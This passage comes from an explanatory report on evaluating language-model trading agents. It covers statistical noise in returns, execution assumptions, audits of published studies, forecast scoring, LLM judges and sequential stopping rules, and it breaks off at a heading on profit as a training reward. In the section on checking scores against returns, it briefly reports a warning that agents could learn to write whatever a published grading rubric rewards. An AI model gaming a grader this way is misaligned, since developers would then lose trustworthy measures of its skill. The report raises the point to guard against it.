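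Barton and colleagues then tested what would have happened if every position had closed automatically at a loss of 2% or a gain of 4%. The average result improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.57. Both results come from the same positions in the same market, so most of the luck cancels. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable. The best lost 0.095% per position, and its interval included zero.

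A short test can also detect losses from heavy trading. Suppose an agent with 10% annual volatility sells everything and buys something else every day, at a cost of 0.1% a trade. It pays 0.2% a day, or about 8.4% in two months. The standard deviation of its two-month return is about 4.1%, so the loss is about two standard deviations. This cost is equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of −5, and hardly any agent has a positive edge that large. Similarly, in the experiment that hid stock names, the four agents with clearly negative stock selection also traded the most.

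### The same agent, run twice

Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, measured how much an agent's results vary when it trades the same period again. They simulated a year of trading in large US stocks, from June 2025 to June 2026, after the training cutoffs of nearly all the models. When one setup, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, traded that year several times with nothing changed, its Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 0.42 across runs.

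Since the market was identical each time, this variation came entirely from the agent. By the formula for the gap between two models, a variation of 0.42 over one year corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82 between two records. Two identical agents would typically finish 0.59 apart, so one run of each could distinguish two different agents only if they were at least about 1.2 apart. Over two months, the same correlation would make each run vary by about 1.0.

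Qu and Chen used this range to test which parts of their agent were useful. They removed its news feed, memory, economic data and other parts in turn, and the average Sharpe ratio rose each time, by 0.09 to 0.66. It is unlikely that every part did harm, and no removal changed the ratio by clearly more than the run-to-run variation. A version stripped of almost everything did about as well as the full agent.

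Qu and Chen also ran twelve agents in a broker's paper trading account for 18 trading days in June and July 2026. The standard error for a test that short is 3.7, and they treat the returns as indicative only.

Barton and colleagues found the same kind of variation in live trading. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. Moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes changed one result from a loss of $88 to a gain of $21, and another from a gain of $9 to a loss of $75. The rank correlation between agents' performance in one period and the next was 0.018, about what a random reshuffle would give.

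Averaging five runs of an agent costs little and would cut a standard deviation of 0.42 to about 0.19. But as Xu and colleagues point out, extra runs do not add market history, so they barely reduce the standard error that comes from the test's length.

### How orders fill and what they cost

Simulated tests must assume a price for each trade. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran five language models and seven simple rules through the same artificial price histories under six sets of assumptions. In the easiest set, every order filled immediately at the closing price. In the standard set, orders filled one period late, the agent's own trades moved the price slightly, and some orders could fail.

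Xue compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In calm markets, tau between the rankings under the easy and the standard assumptions was 0.82, so about one pair of traders in eleven swapped places. In volatile markets it was 0.21, and about two pairs in five swapped places. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from ninth to second, while a simple rule that balances risk between assets fell from first to sixth.

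The volatile case is extreme, with only two assets and twelve decisions per run, and the two agreement figures have wide, overlapping intervals (0.00 to 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.94). With ten assets instead of two, agreement in a slightly smaller field rose from 0.24 to 0.85. Rankings by total return were also steadier, with agreement of 0.70 in the volatile markets. A late fill can greatly change a volatility estimate based on twelve returns while barely changing the final balance. The study's assumptions are stress tests and do not measure any real market's costs. Still, Agent Market Arena traded its assets one at a time for 42 days, which is closer to Xue's unstable case than to the stable one.

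Trading costs do not average out over time as noise does. In another research group's reproduction of the agent system TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs. A one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.0, so neither figure shows that the system has any skill. The fall is more reliable because costs are deducted from the same trades, although Xu and colleagues could not reconstruct every component from the published figures. If the true ratio were 0.43, a test would need about 34 years of trading to reach 80% power, and at 0.22 it would need about 128.

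*LiveTradeBench* charges no fees and assumes that trades do not affect prices. Agent Market Arena's results also exclude costs, as Qu and Chen note. Including costs could therefore change which agents rank highest in either table, since agents that trade more would pay more.

### What published studies leave out

These problems are common in research on language-model trading. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, reviewed 91 papers after fixing the list, the scoring rules and five predictions. Seventy-five of the papers contain a trading test.

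| What the study does | Papers, out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Deducts a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Models costs from market data | 7 | 9% |
| Reports a number of tries | 23 | 31% |
| Adjusts its result for the number of tries | 7 | 9% |
| Runs a live or forward test | 6 | 8% |

The median test lasted 12 months, and a quarter lasted six months or less. The standard error of the Sharpe ratio is 1.0 for a 12-month test and 1.4 for a six-month test. Only 13 papers give a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median of those ratios is 2.0. In a 12-month test, a ratio of 2.0 would be two standard errors above zero, before adjusting for omitted trading costs or unreported attempts.

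Zhang correctly predicted that the median test would last a year or less and that most papers would do nothing about possible leakage. Zhang's other three predictions failed. One was that fewer than 10% of papers would report either an adjusted result or how many versions they tried, but Zhang found that 40% did. More than half of the reported counts were repeated runs of one setup, which measure how much an agent varies, not how many strategies the researchers searched. Without those papers, the share is still 23%, so Zhang counts the prediction as failed.

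Zhang also expected shorter tests to have higher Sharpe ratios, as they would if luck drove the results. The correlation was in that direction but only −0.10. The median ratio was 1.62 among papers that deducted costs and 3.46 among the two that did not. With only 13 papers, neither comparison could have detected much, and Zhang does not treat the cost difference as evidence.

The audit also covers only papers from one hand-picked collection. Language models scored the papers, and a program checked that every quotation was real. A second scorer disagreed on about one paper in ten for the more subjective questions. Zhang sells research software in this field, but has published the scores and quotations for others to check.

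Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies in more detail, checking each for six possible weaknesses: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, costs, the selection of versions and the range of market conditions. No study fully dealt with any of the first five, and only four gave even minimal evidence from more than one set of market conditions. Half of the 14 studies to which the cost question applied did not mention costs, the same share as in Zhang's larger sample, and none corrected its results for the number of versions tried.

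Xu and colleagues chose their sample by judgement and refined the criteria as they went, so their counts cannot be generalized to the whole field. They also assessed what each paper documents, and a study that never mentions its trading costs may have inflated its results a lot or hardly at all.

### "AI can trade" and "AI cannot pick stocks"

People who say that AI can trade cite Qwen's 22% gain, InvestorAgent's ratio of 6.47 and the results of supervised chatbots in Spain. Qwen's gain came from a leveraged account over 17 days, and InvestorAgent's ratio came from trading a stock that rose 47%. The Spanish result is stronger evidence because it covered ten months and 35 stocks and was positive for all four chatbots. However, a person corrected every score, so at best it is evidence about people working with chatbots.

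The opposite conclusion draws on Alpha Arena's four losing models, the DXAP fleet and the poor long-run record of FinMem and FinAgent. But a live loss is weak evidence too. A trader with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, like Model B, would lose money in about 46% of 17-day tests and 42% of two-month tests. Even over ten months, it would lose money about a third of the time.

Showing that an agent has no useful edge takes longer still. If its measured ratio stayed at zero, it would take about fifteen years for the 95% interval to exclude 0.5. Shorter tests can rule out larger claims. In the Spanish test, the naive prompts had a ratio of 0.2, with an interval reaching up to about 2.4, so it is unlikely that anyone could earn a ratio of 3 by asking a 2025 chatbot which Spanish stocks to buy.

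## Judging investment reasoning before returns are informative

A developer who must choose between two chatbots next month cannot wait fifteen years to learn that one has no useful edge. Many developers therefore score something that arrives sooner than profit or in larger quantities, such as the model's forecasts, its agreement with experienced investors, or the reasons it writes for its trades. Forecasts are closely related to profit and share much of its noise. Scores for written reasons are much less noisy, but a high score may be unrelated to profit.

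### Scoring every forecast

A portfolio combines many opinions into one daily gain or loss, while scoring the forecasts keeps the opinions separate. Suppose a model predicts next month's returns for five stocks and gives the probability that each will rise:

| Stock | Predicted return | Probability of a rise | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +3% | 70% | +1% |
| Bank | +2% | 65% | +4% |
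| Chipmaker | +1% | 55% | −2% |
| Drugmaker | −1% | 45% | +2% |
| Retailer | −2% | 35% | −5% |

The *hit rate* is the share of forecasts that got the direction right. The model was right about the airline, the bank and the retailer, so its hit rate is 60%.

*Rank correlation* compares the order of the predicted returns with the order of the actual ones. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n stocks:

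rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The predicted ranks run from 1 to 5 down the table, and the actual ranks are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5. The squared differences add up to 10, so the rank correlation is 1 − 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5.

A *probability score* also accounts for how sure the model was. The most common one, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where a rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0. The airline's squared gap is (0.70 − 1)², or 0.09, and the average for all five stocks is 0.19. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

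Each measure leaves something out. The hit rate does not account for the size of gains and losses, so the seller of crash insurance who profits in 49 months out of 50 has a 98% hit rate despite a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Rank correlation measures only the order of returns, so it can be perfect in a month when every stock the model bought fell. The Brier score does not account for how far prices moved.

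With five stocks, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.5, so the model's result could easily be luck. These measures are appealing because a model can make many forecasts. A model that forecasts 500 stocks a day makes 31,500 forecasts in a quarter. If they were all independent, the hit rate would have a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, and a hit rate of 51% would be more than three standard errors above chance.

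### Forecasts made on the same day

Forecasts made on the same day share much of their luck, as a portfolio's correlated bets do. Rank correlation removes the movement that all stocks share, but a jump in the oil price still helps or hurts every forecast about an airline or an oil company.

A safer method is to calculate one rank correlation per day and count each day as a single observation. With 500 unrelated stocks, the daily correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.045, so an average of 0.01 over a quarter would have a t-statistic of 1.8. If industry and style movements raise the standard deviation to 0.10, the t-statistic falls to 0.8.

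That 0.8 is also the expected t-statistic of a trading record with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 after one quarter. The two figures match because a long-short portfolio that holds every stock in proportion to its forecast makes money on roughly the same days that the rank correlation is positive. Before costs, its profit and loss therefore provides about as much evidence as the forecasts do.

Scoring forecasts helps more when the portfolio uses only some of them, but the gain can still be small. In the Spanish stock test, the portfolio held ten of the 35 stocks. If the forecasts were equally reliable and the stocks' movements unrelated, scoring all 35 would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by only about a fifth, because the most extreme forecasts already carry most of the information.

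Overlapping forecasts also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A model that predicts ten-day returns every day makes 63 sets of forecasts in a quarter, but a quarter contains only about six separate ten-day periods.

Hit rates can look impressive over a short window. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) used them to compare market reports by journalists and by GPT-4o over 30 days. Three language models and three experienced investors read the reports and picked only the stocks they were confident about. With journalists' closing reports, the language models were right about the overnight move 59% to 66% of the time, but with journalists' morning reports they were right about the move by the close only 39% to 45% of the time.

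One of the human investors had a hit rate of 42% with journalists' closing reports and 75% with one type of GPT-4o report. The gap is large, but the sample is only 30 nights, and if one night's trades mostly succeed or fail together, the standard error is about nine percentage points. Both the people and the models also bought more often than they sold, so a month in which stocks tended to open higher would have raised their hit rates even if they had no skill.

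Huang and colleagues recommend using language models as standard test investors, since a model with its randomness switched off gives the same answers each time. This would remove the variation between runs but not the effect of luck over those 30 days.

### A tournament that ended in a tie

Questions about unrelated events are closer to independent than stocks are. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament in which AI programs, or bots, answer questions on subjects from elections to technology. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the main tournament repeats every four months, and hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

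*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome a probability of 49% when the professionals gave it 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
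|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so it was about 0.08 standard errors from zero. The standard error was therefore roughly 3.2 points, and the 95% interval was about −6.5 to 6.0. The two teams may be equally good, or either may be several points better.

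A single season was enough to show a gap of 20 points, about six of these standard errors. If the true gap were 1.25 points, as measured in spring, detecting it with 80% power would take about forty times as many questions as the summer comparison had, or thirteen years at three seasons a year. The professionals and bots shared 99 scored questions in spring, so even dozens of questions on varied subjects cannot tell two good forecasters apart.

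The choice of team mattered more than the remaining gap between the professionals and the bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Individual rankings are even noisier, but four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

### Forecasts that copy the price

A probability score also depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A comparison between forecasters is fair only if they answer the same questions.

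The important benchmark for an investment model is the market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, costs 90 cents, and the event has a 90% chance. A model that copies the price will have an average Brier score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But buying the contract makes no money on average, and trading costs turn it into a loss.

ForecastBench scores both people and AI systems on future events, and some of its questions come with a market price. In the pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 11, 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market price. None beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people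 with exceptional forecasting records.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The company argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecasts only when the market moves, and that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what they can show. To find out whether a model has an edge, an investor should score its forecasts against the market price when each forecast was made, and only where the two differ.

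### Agreement with experienced investors

Expert labels let a developer evaluate a model without waiting for returns. Investors mark what they consider the right answer, and the developer counts how often the model agrees. AIA Labs, a research group at the large hedge fund Bridgewater, did this with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks in which a model filters and interprets documents for investors. One task is to decide whether a news article matters to a professional who invests based on economic trends. For example, an article about a small company's first share sale is financially relevant but too minor to interest such an investor.

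Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and split the news labels into three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best prompted frontier model reached 78.2%, just below the 80% investors expected from a system they could trust in daily work.

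To do better, the team trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled examples. The first labels came from outside workers without investment expertise, and many were wrong. Bridgewater trained a model on those labels and sent its experts only the cases where the model's answer still differed from the label. The team then used reinforcement learning on the corrected examples, alternating the six tasks during training. The resulting model scored 84.7% on separate test examples. It made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost less than a thirteenth as much per task.

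About 280 labeled documents are enough to detect a gap of 6.5 percentage points with an expected t-statistic of 2, even if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Investors can label that many in days, but they would need 32 years of unrelated trading returns from Models A and B to reach the same t-statistic.

But this experiment measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not returns. If those investors share a mistaken belief, a model that learns it will score higher. How good a score of 84.7% is also depends on how often two investors agree. If they agree 85% of the time, 84.7% would be close to the limit. The tasks are also several steps away from a trade. A model can find every important article and still misjudge how much of the news the price already reflects.

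The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that fine-tuning can teach a model to sort documents as a particular group of investors would. This is useful if those investors' judgment makes money, but the labels cannot show whether it does.

### Language models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so many developers use other language models to grade a trading model's reasoning. The judge model scores the *rationale*, the written explanation for a trade, against a *rubric*, which lists qualities and describes each mark. ValueBlindBench, a test protocol by Chang and colleagues, checks whether such grades are reliable enough to publish.

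Four language models each made 250 trading decisions, 50 in each of five market periods. For every decision, the model saw 60 one-minute price bars for cryptocurrencies, along with its portfolio and trading limits, and wrote a short rationale with its trades. The researchers added 100 rationales designed to expose biases in the judges, for a total of 1,100 cases, or *trajectories*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each one three times, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each one once, for 5,500 judge calls. All three judges were also among the four models that made the trading decisions.

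The rubric had six qualities, each marked from 1 to 5. Chang and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of judges with weighted kappa, which compares the judges' actual disagreement with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the difference between the scores, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Before scoring began, the researchers decided to publish the results if the average kappa was at least 0.4, treat an average between 0.2 and 0.4 as evidence of a problem with the method, and report no ranking if it was below 0.2.

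| Quality | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Coherence of the trades | 0.94 |
| Fit with the level of risk | 0.88 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.79 |
| Position size | 0.76 |
| Use of information | 0.60 |
| Awareness of trading limits | 0.20 |
| All qualities combined | 0.72 |

The combined figure passes easily, which hides the failure on trading limits. That failure matters a good deal to an investor, since a model that writes about its limits may still break them. The researchers rewrote that part of the rubric so that top marks required explicit arithmetic, such as calculating the cash left after the trade and comparing borrowing with its cap. When GPT-5.5 regraded 120 rationales, the average mark fell by 0.42 and Qwen3 replaced Claude as the best on trading limits. Claude's earlier lead came partly from writing about the limits without doing the sums.

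The judges ranked Claude first overall, even when the grades Claude gave were excluded. The other three models were within 0.03 points of one another, and their order changed with the choice of judge. A ranking of all four would therefore have included differences that the judges could not measure.

### Correct but too short

Fifty of the added rationales were long, confident and wrong. The judges gave them an average of 1.44 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary rationales, so confident writing alone did not earn high scores. Another fifty were correct but terse, with at most 60 tokens (words or word fragments), and the judges scored them almost as low, at 1.54 on average.

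Chang and colleagues describe this as a sharp penalty near 60 tokens, but length alone cannot explain it. By a simple word count, about 84% of Gemini's ordinary rationales were also under 60 tokens, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average marks differed by only 0.009. The terse test cases probably lacked something else that the rubric rewards, such as a discussion of uncertainty, which the researchers had told the writers to leave out. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether answers lost marks for being short or for not covering every item in the rubric.

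Either explanation is bad for a developer who uses the grades to choose a model. A system that makes good trades and explains them in one line could get a lower grade than one that writes a complete memo about mediocre trades. Training a model on these grades would teach it to write complete memos.

The experiment has two larger limits. First, its decisions use an hour of minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, although the paper presents long-horizon investing as the main reason for such a protocol. Analysts judging a company over five years need information about its accounts, competitors and management, which 60 price bars don't provide. Second, the judges can agree and still be wrong, because three language models trained on similar text may all rate the same kind of bad argument highly.

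Chang and colleagues say they are not measuring investment skill. They also reject human experts as a final standard, because a committee of investors faces the same delayed returns and may also reward a polished memo. They would put human panels through the same agreement tests as the language models.

### Scoring the whole process

An agent's records contain more than its written reasons. They show which data it looked at, which trades it proposed, and whether its software carried them out. CLQT, the benchmark by Qu and Chen, turns these records into a scorecard with five parts, which it calls axes:

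| Axis | What it measures | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether trades follow from the agent's analysis | Half is the share of trades in the direction of the signals, and half is a language-model judge's mark |
| Acuity | Whether the agent follows useful signals and ignores distractions | Correlation of proposed trades with momentum, earnings surprises and news sentiment, minus their correlation with volatility and a short-term price indicator |
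| Composure | Whether it stays calm in volatile markets | How little its trading increases with volatility, averaged with the consistency of its strategy |
| Discipline | Whether it keeps within its limits unaided | Share of decisions within the limits, averaged with a score for needing few automatic corrections |
| Reliability | Whether it completes valid decisions | Completion rate, reduced for formatting errors and answers that were cut off |

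The clearest results concerned reliability. In the 18-day paper-trading test, two agents often left their portfolios unchanged because of technical failures that could be mistaken for decisions to wait. According to the records, Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps before submitting its trades, and MiniMax-M3 sent answers in an invalid format. Together, they failed to trade on 17 of the 24 agent-days before Qu and Chen changed the software, and on none of the 12 afterwards. The test had no comparison group, and several changes came at once, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Profit and loss over the same 18 days could not have shown this improvement.

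In the year-long simulation, agents traded in the direction of their signals 58% of the time, but the judge, whose rating makes up half of the Coherence score, gave their portfolios an average of only 2.1 out of 5 for following from the stated analysis. In one case, the analysis called for less Tesla stock, but the agent bought more. Some of the mismatch came from the software, which adjusted the agents' proposed holdings before trading.

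To check the judge, one author graded 50 decisions without seeing the judge's marks or the models' names. The rank correlation between the author's marks and the judge's was 0.60, close to the 0.65 between two language-model judges on 633 decisions. This suggests that the judge's marks for the explanations are similar to those a person would give, though the check used only one human grader.

Acuity is less convincing. It assumes that momentum, earnings surprises and news sentiment are the useful signals, and Qu and Chen acknowledge they have not shown that these signals predicted returns during the test. When they removed the agent's news, economic data and quantitative tools, Acuity fell from about 0.07 to −0.01. They call this a collapse, but elsewhere they say that scores in this range cannot be told apart from zero.

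An agent's overall score is the average of its percentile on each axis, so adding or removing a competitor can change it. The ranking also depends on how the axes are defined. When Qu and Chen revised three of the five axes during their work, about one pair of agents in five swapped places (Kendall's tau of 0.58).

### Checking the substitute against returns

All these measures face the same objection. A developer who uses a score in place of profit needs to know that high scores go with high profits, and the only way to find out is to compare the scores with returns, which brings back the noise the score was meant to avoid.

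Pooling many models can overcome this, because luck that ruins one model's record partly averages out across hundreds. Suppose the true annual Sharpe ratios of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a score has a correlation of 0.6 with those true ratios. Such a score would be very useful. But three months of luck adds a standard deviation of 2 to each measured ratio, which reduces the correlation that a developer can see:

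visible correlation = 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ √(0.5² + 2²) = 0.15

The table gives the number of models needed to detect the link if their returns are unrelated.

| Length of each model's record | Visible correlation | Models for an expected t-statistic of 2 | Models for 80% power, one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.15 | 190 | 290 |
| One year | 0.27 | 56 | 86 |
| Four years | 0.42 | 22 | 34 |

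This is demanding but possible for a large firm, and it has to be done only once for each score. If the link holds, the developer can score the next model in an afternoon. The models should cover several periods, however, because in a quarter when cautious portfolios do well, any score that favours caution will seem to predict returns.

Pooling many decisions could also show whether grades predict profit. As with bets under Grinold's law, detecting a correlation of 0.05 between grade and profit takes about 1,600 independent decisions. ValueBlindBench has 1,000 ordinary rationales, but if the four models faced the same 250 market moments, it could reliably detect only a correlation well above 0.13. Since each decision covers an hour of past prices, the returns already exist. Chang and colleagues could easily have compared them with the grades, but they leave that to later work.

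Some studies have made small comparisons of this kind. *LiveTradeBench*, for example, compared chatbot rankings with 50 days of returns. CLQT's results also allow a comparison. Qu and Chen stress that the agent with the highest overall score did not have the highest Sharpe ratio, but the two highest ratios, 2.99 and 3.21, differed by less than a single agent's results varied between runs.

Across nine of the ten setups, overall scores and Sharpe ratios have a rank correlation of 0.87. Including the tenth, which completed only 5 of its 26 trading rounds, lowers the correlation to 0.36. The higher figure is the most encouraging sign that a process score may be related to profit, but it is weak evidence because the nine setups used only five language models and traded the same large stocks in a single rising year. Setups that followed a fixed sequence of steps also tended to do better on both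 measures, and Qu and Chen calculate Acuity and Discipline partly according to the kind of setup.

*Learning to Trade Like an Expert* trains open models on multiple-choice questions drawn from textbooks and past markets, then tests whether good answers carry over to a trading simulation that moves through time. The trained models did better than other open models and came close to frontier models. But the simulation is also made of multiple-choice questions, so it tests whether the skill lasts over a sequence of decisions more than whether it earns money in live markets.

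A score with a proven link to returns can lose that link once developers optimise for the score. Chang and colleagues warn that agents could learn to write whatever a published rubric rewards, and recommend keeping some versions of the rubric secret and checking the grades against profit afterwards. The 190 models used to establish the link would not have been trained to get high grades from the judge, but later models might be.

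## Using profit and loss in model-development decisions

After three months of live trading, a developer has to decide which version of a model to keep, whether to give it real money and what the next version should learn from. The profit record provides some evidence on these questions but can't settle them alone. How much weight it deserves depends on what the developer knew before the test, how often they checked the results and how serious a mistake would be.

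### Shrinking a short result

Suppose a firm knows from experience that the true annual Sharpe ratios of its candidates centre on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new candidate has a measured ratio of 3.0 over three months. A true ratio of 3.0 would be six standard deviations above the firm's average, whereas the luck in a three-month measurement has a standard deviation of 2, so most of the 3.0 is probably luck.

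Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into an estimate. If the true ratios and the luck both follow bell curves:

best estimate = prior average + (measured ratio − prior average) × T ÷ (T + 1 ÷ τ²)

The prior average is what the firm expected before the test, T is the length of the record in years and τ is the standard deviation of the true ratios. With τ at 0.5, 1 ÷ τ² is 4, so the firm's experience counts for as much as four years of trading. The three-month record gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 6%, which makes the best estimate 0.18. Statisticians call this pull toward the prior average *shrinkage*. The good quarter raises the chance that the candidate's true ratio is above zero from 50% to about 64%.

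| Length of record | Weight on the record if true ratios vary by 0.25 | By 0.5 | By 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.5% | 6% | 20% |
| One year | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Four years | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Sixteen years | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The answer depends on how much the developer assumes true ratios vary between strategies. A firm can estimate this from its own records, because the variance of many measured ratios is the variance of the true ones plus the variance due to luck. In Gencay's search with 102 recorded tries, the measured ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, and five years of luck alone would give 0.45. If the tries were unrelated, the true ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.17. The best strategy's ratio of 1.69 then shrinks to about 0.22, and its ratio over the next four years was 0.18. A match this close is partly chance, since a four-year ratio has a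 standard error of 0.5, but the calculation correctly predicted a large fall from the earlier results.

Shrinkage needs no extra correction for picking the best of many tries, as long as the prior describes all of them. A bell-curve prior may be wrong for a firm that occasionally finds an exceptional model, as a high-frequency trader might. Such a firm should shrink extreme results less than the formula implies.

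### Models that change faster than their records

A model is harder to approve if the developer insists on proof that it is profitable. Testing Model A with 80% power takes about six years, and testing a model with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 takes a year and a half. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, gaps of eleven and four months. A developer who moves an agent to each new model will usually replace the old one before it has traded long enough for such a test.

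If the data, risk rules and testing method stay the same across versions of a model, developers can pool the versions' results to judge the process as a whole. Six years of results from nine versions, for example, can show whether the process makes money, though not which versions did. Developers can also use the estimate for the old version as the prior mean for the new one, instead of starting at zero each time.

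Keeping the old version running on paper beside its replacement also helps. The two will probably make similar trades, so comparing them cancels out much of the luck. Differences in trading costs or risk will show up quickly, but a difference in skill will still take years to detect unless it is large.

### Looking at the results every day

A live record changes every day, and most developers check it. The usual threshold of about 2 for the t-statistic is meant for a single check at a time chosen in advance. Someone who checks daily and stops at the first good result has many more chances to mistake luck for skill.

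Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, because they do not want to keep giving patients an inferior treatment. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 trials and found that 33 investigators had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He also gave the chance that two equally good treatments will show a "significant" difference at some point:

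| Number of checks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Three months of daily checks make 63 checks, so the chance of a false positive is about one in three. Roughly half of these false positives are gains. A developer who approves a model the first time its t-statistic passes 2 will approve about one useless model in six, compared with one in forty for a single check at the end. With endless checking the chance of a false positive reaches 100%, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also notes. The total profit of a model with no skill moves at random, and given enough time it will move more than any fixed number of standard errors from zero.

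Stopping early also produces the most exaggerated performance estimates. A t-statistic of 2 after 20 trading days corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 7.1. With the firm's prior from the earlier example, that estimate shrinks to 0.14.

The date on which profit and loss is checked can change which strategy looks better. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Rashid, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry that used language models to trade Tesla shares and a simple voting rule to trade Bitcoin. On June 4, the Bitcoin rule was up 6.4% and the Tesla system 2.0%. By the end of June, the Bitcoin rule had lost 5.3%, while the Tesla system was up 13.5% and ranked first among the Tesla entries. The Tesla system's Sharpe ratio was 4.10 over 33 trading days, about 1.5 standard errors above zero. In a backtest covering the previous nine months, a strategy that traded at random made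 more money than their system on both assets. Rashid and colleagues warn that such short contests cannot separate skill from luck.

### Tests that allow repeated checks

Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each. With ten checks, each must be significant at the 1.06% level, which requires a t-statistic of about 2.56, to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Model A's expected t-statistic reaches that threshold after six and a half years instead of four.

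A variant saves most of the error allowance for the final analysis. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis, allowed two early analyses and a final one. The result had to be significant at the 0.15% level in the first analysis, 1.81% in the second and 4.37% in the last. This raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560, an increase of less than 3%. A developer could copy the design without making a trading test much longer, but the early checks would rarely end the test. In a nine-month test, the first check would come after three months and require a Sharpe ratio above 6.

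Other tests let the developer check the results and stop at any time. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh built one for website experiments in *Always Valid Inference* (2015). After each new result, the test calculates how many times likelier the data are if there is a real effect of a given size than if there is none. It averages this ratio over a range of plausible effect sizes and stops when the average reaches 20. If there is no effect, the average behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1, plays a fair game and never borrows. That gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding $20, so the false-positive rate is at most 5% however often the developer checks.

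The table applies this test to trading returns, with plausible Sharpe ratios spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

| Length of record | Measured Sharpe ratio needed, one planned check | Measured Sharpe ratio needed, unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| One year | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Four years | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Nine years | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Model A's expected result takes about nine years to reach the threshold for unlimited checks, more than twice as long as for a single check. Its actual result may cross the threshold earlier, since each check is another chance to do so. Johari and colleagues, all of whom had worked for or advised the testing company Optimizely, show that such tests can finish sooner on average than fixed-length ones when the size of the effect isn't known beforehand. A website with thousands of visitors an hour can take advantage of this,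 but a trading model's data accumulates much more slowly, one day of results at a time.

The basic method also assumes a known form for the data, such as a bell curve. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops intervals that stay valid at every check, under assumptions about as weak as those behind ordinary large-sample intervals. These intervals suit fat-tailed returns better, but they are approximations that improve as the record gets longer, and no such test can account for a crash that has not happened yet.

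### Profit as a training reward

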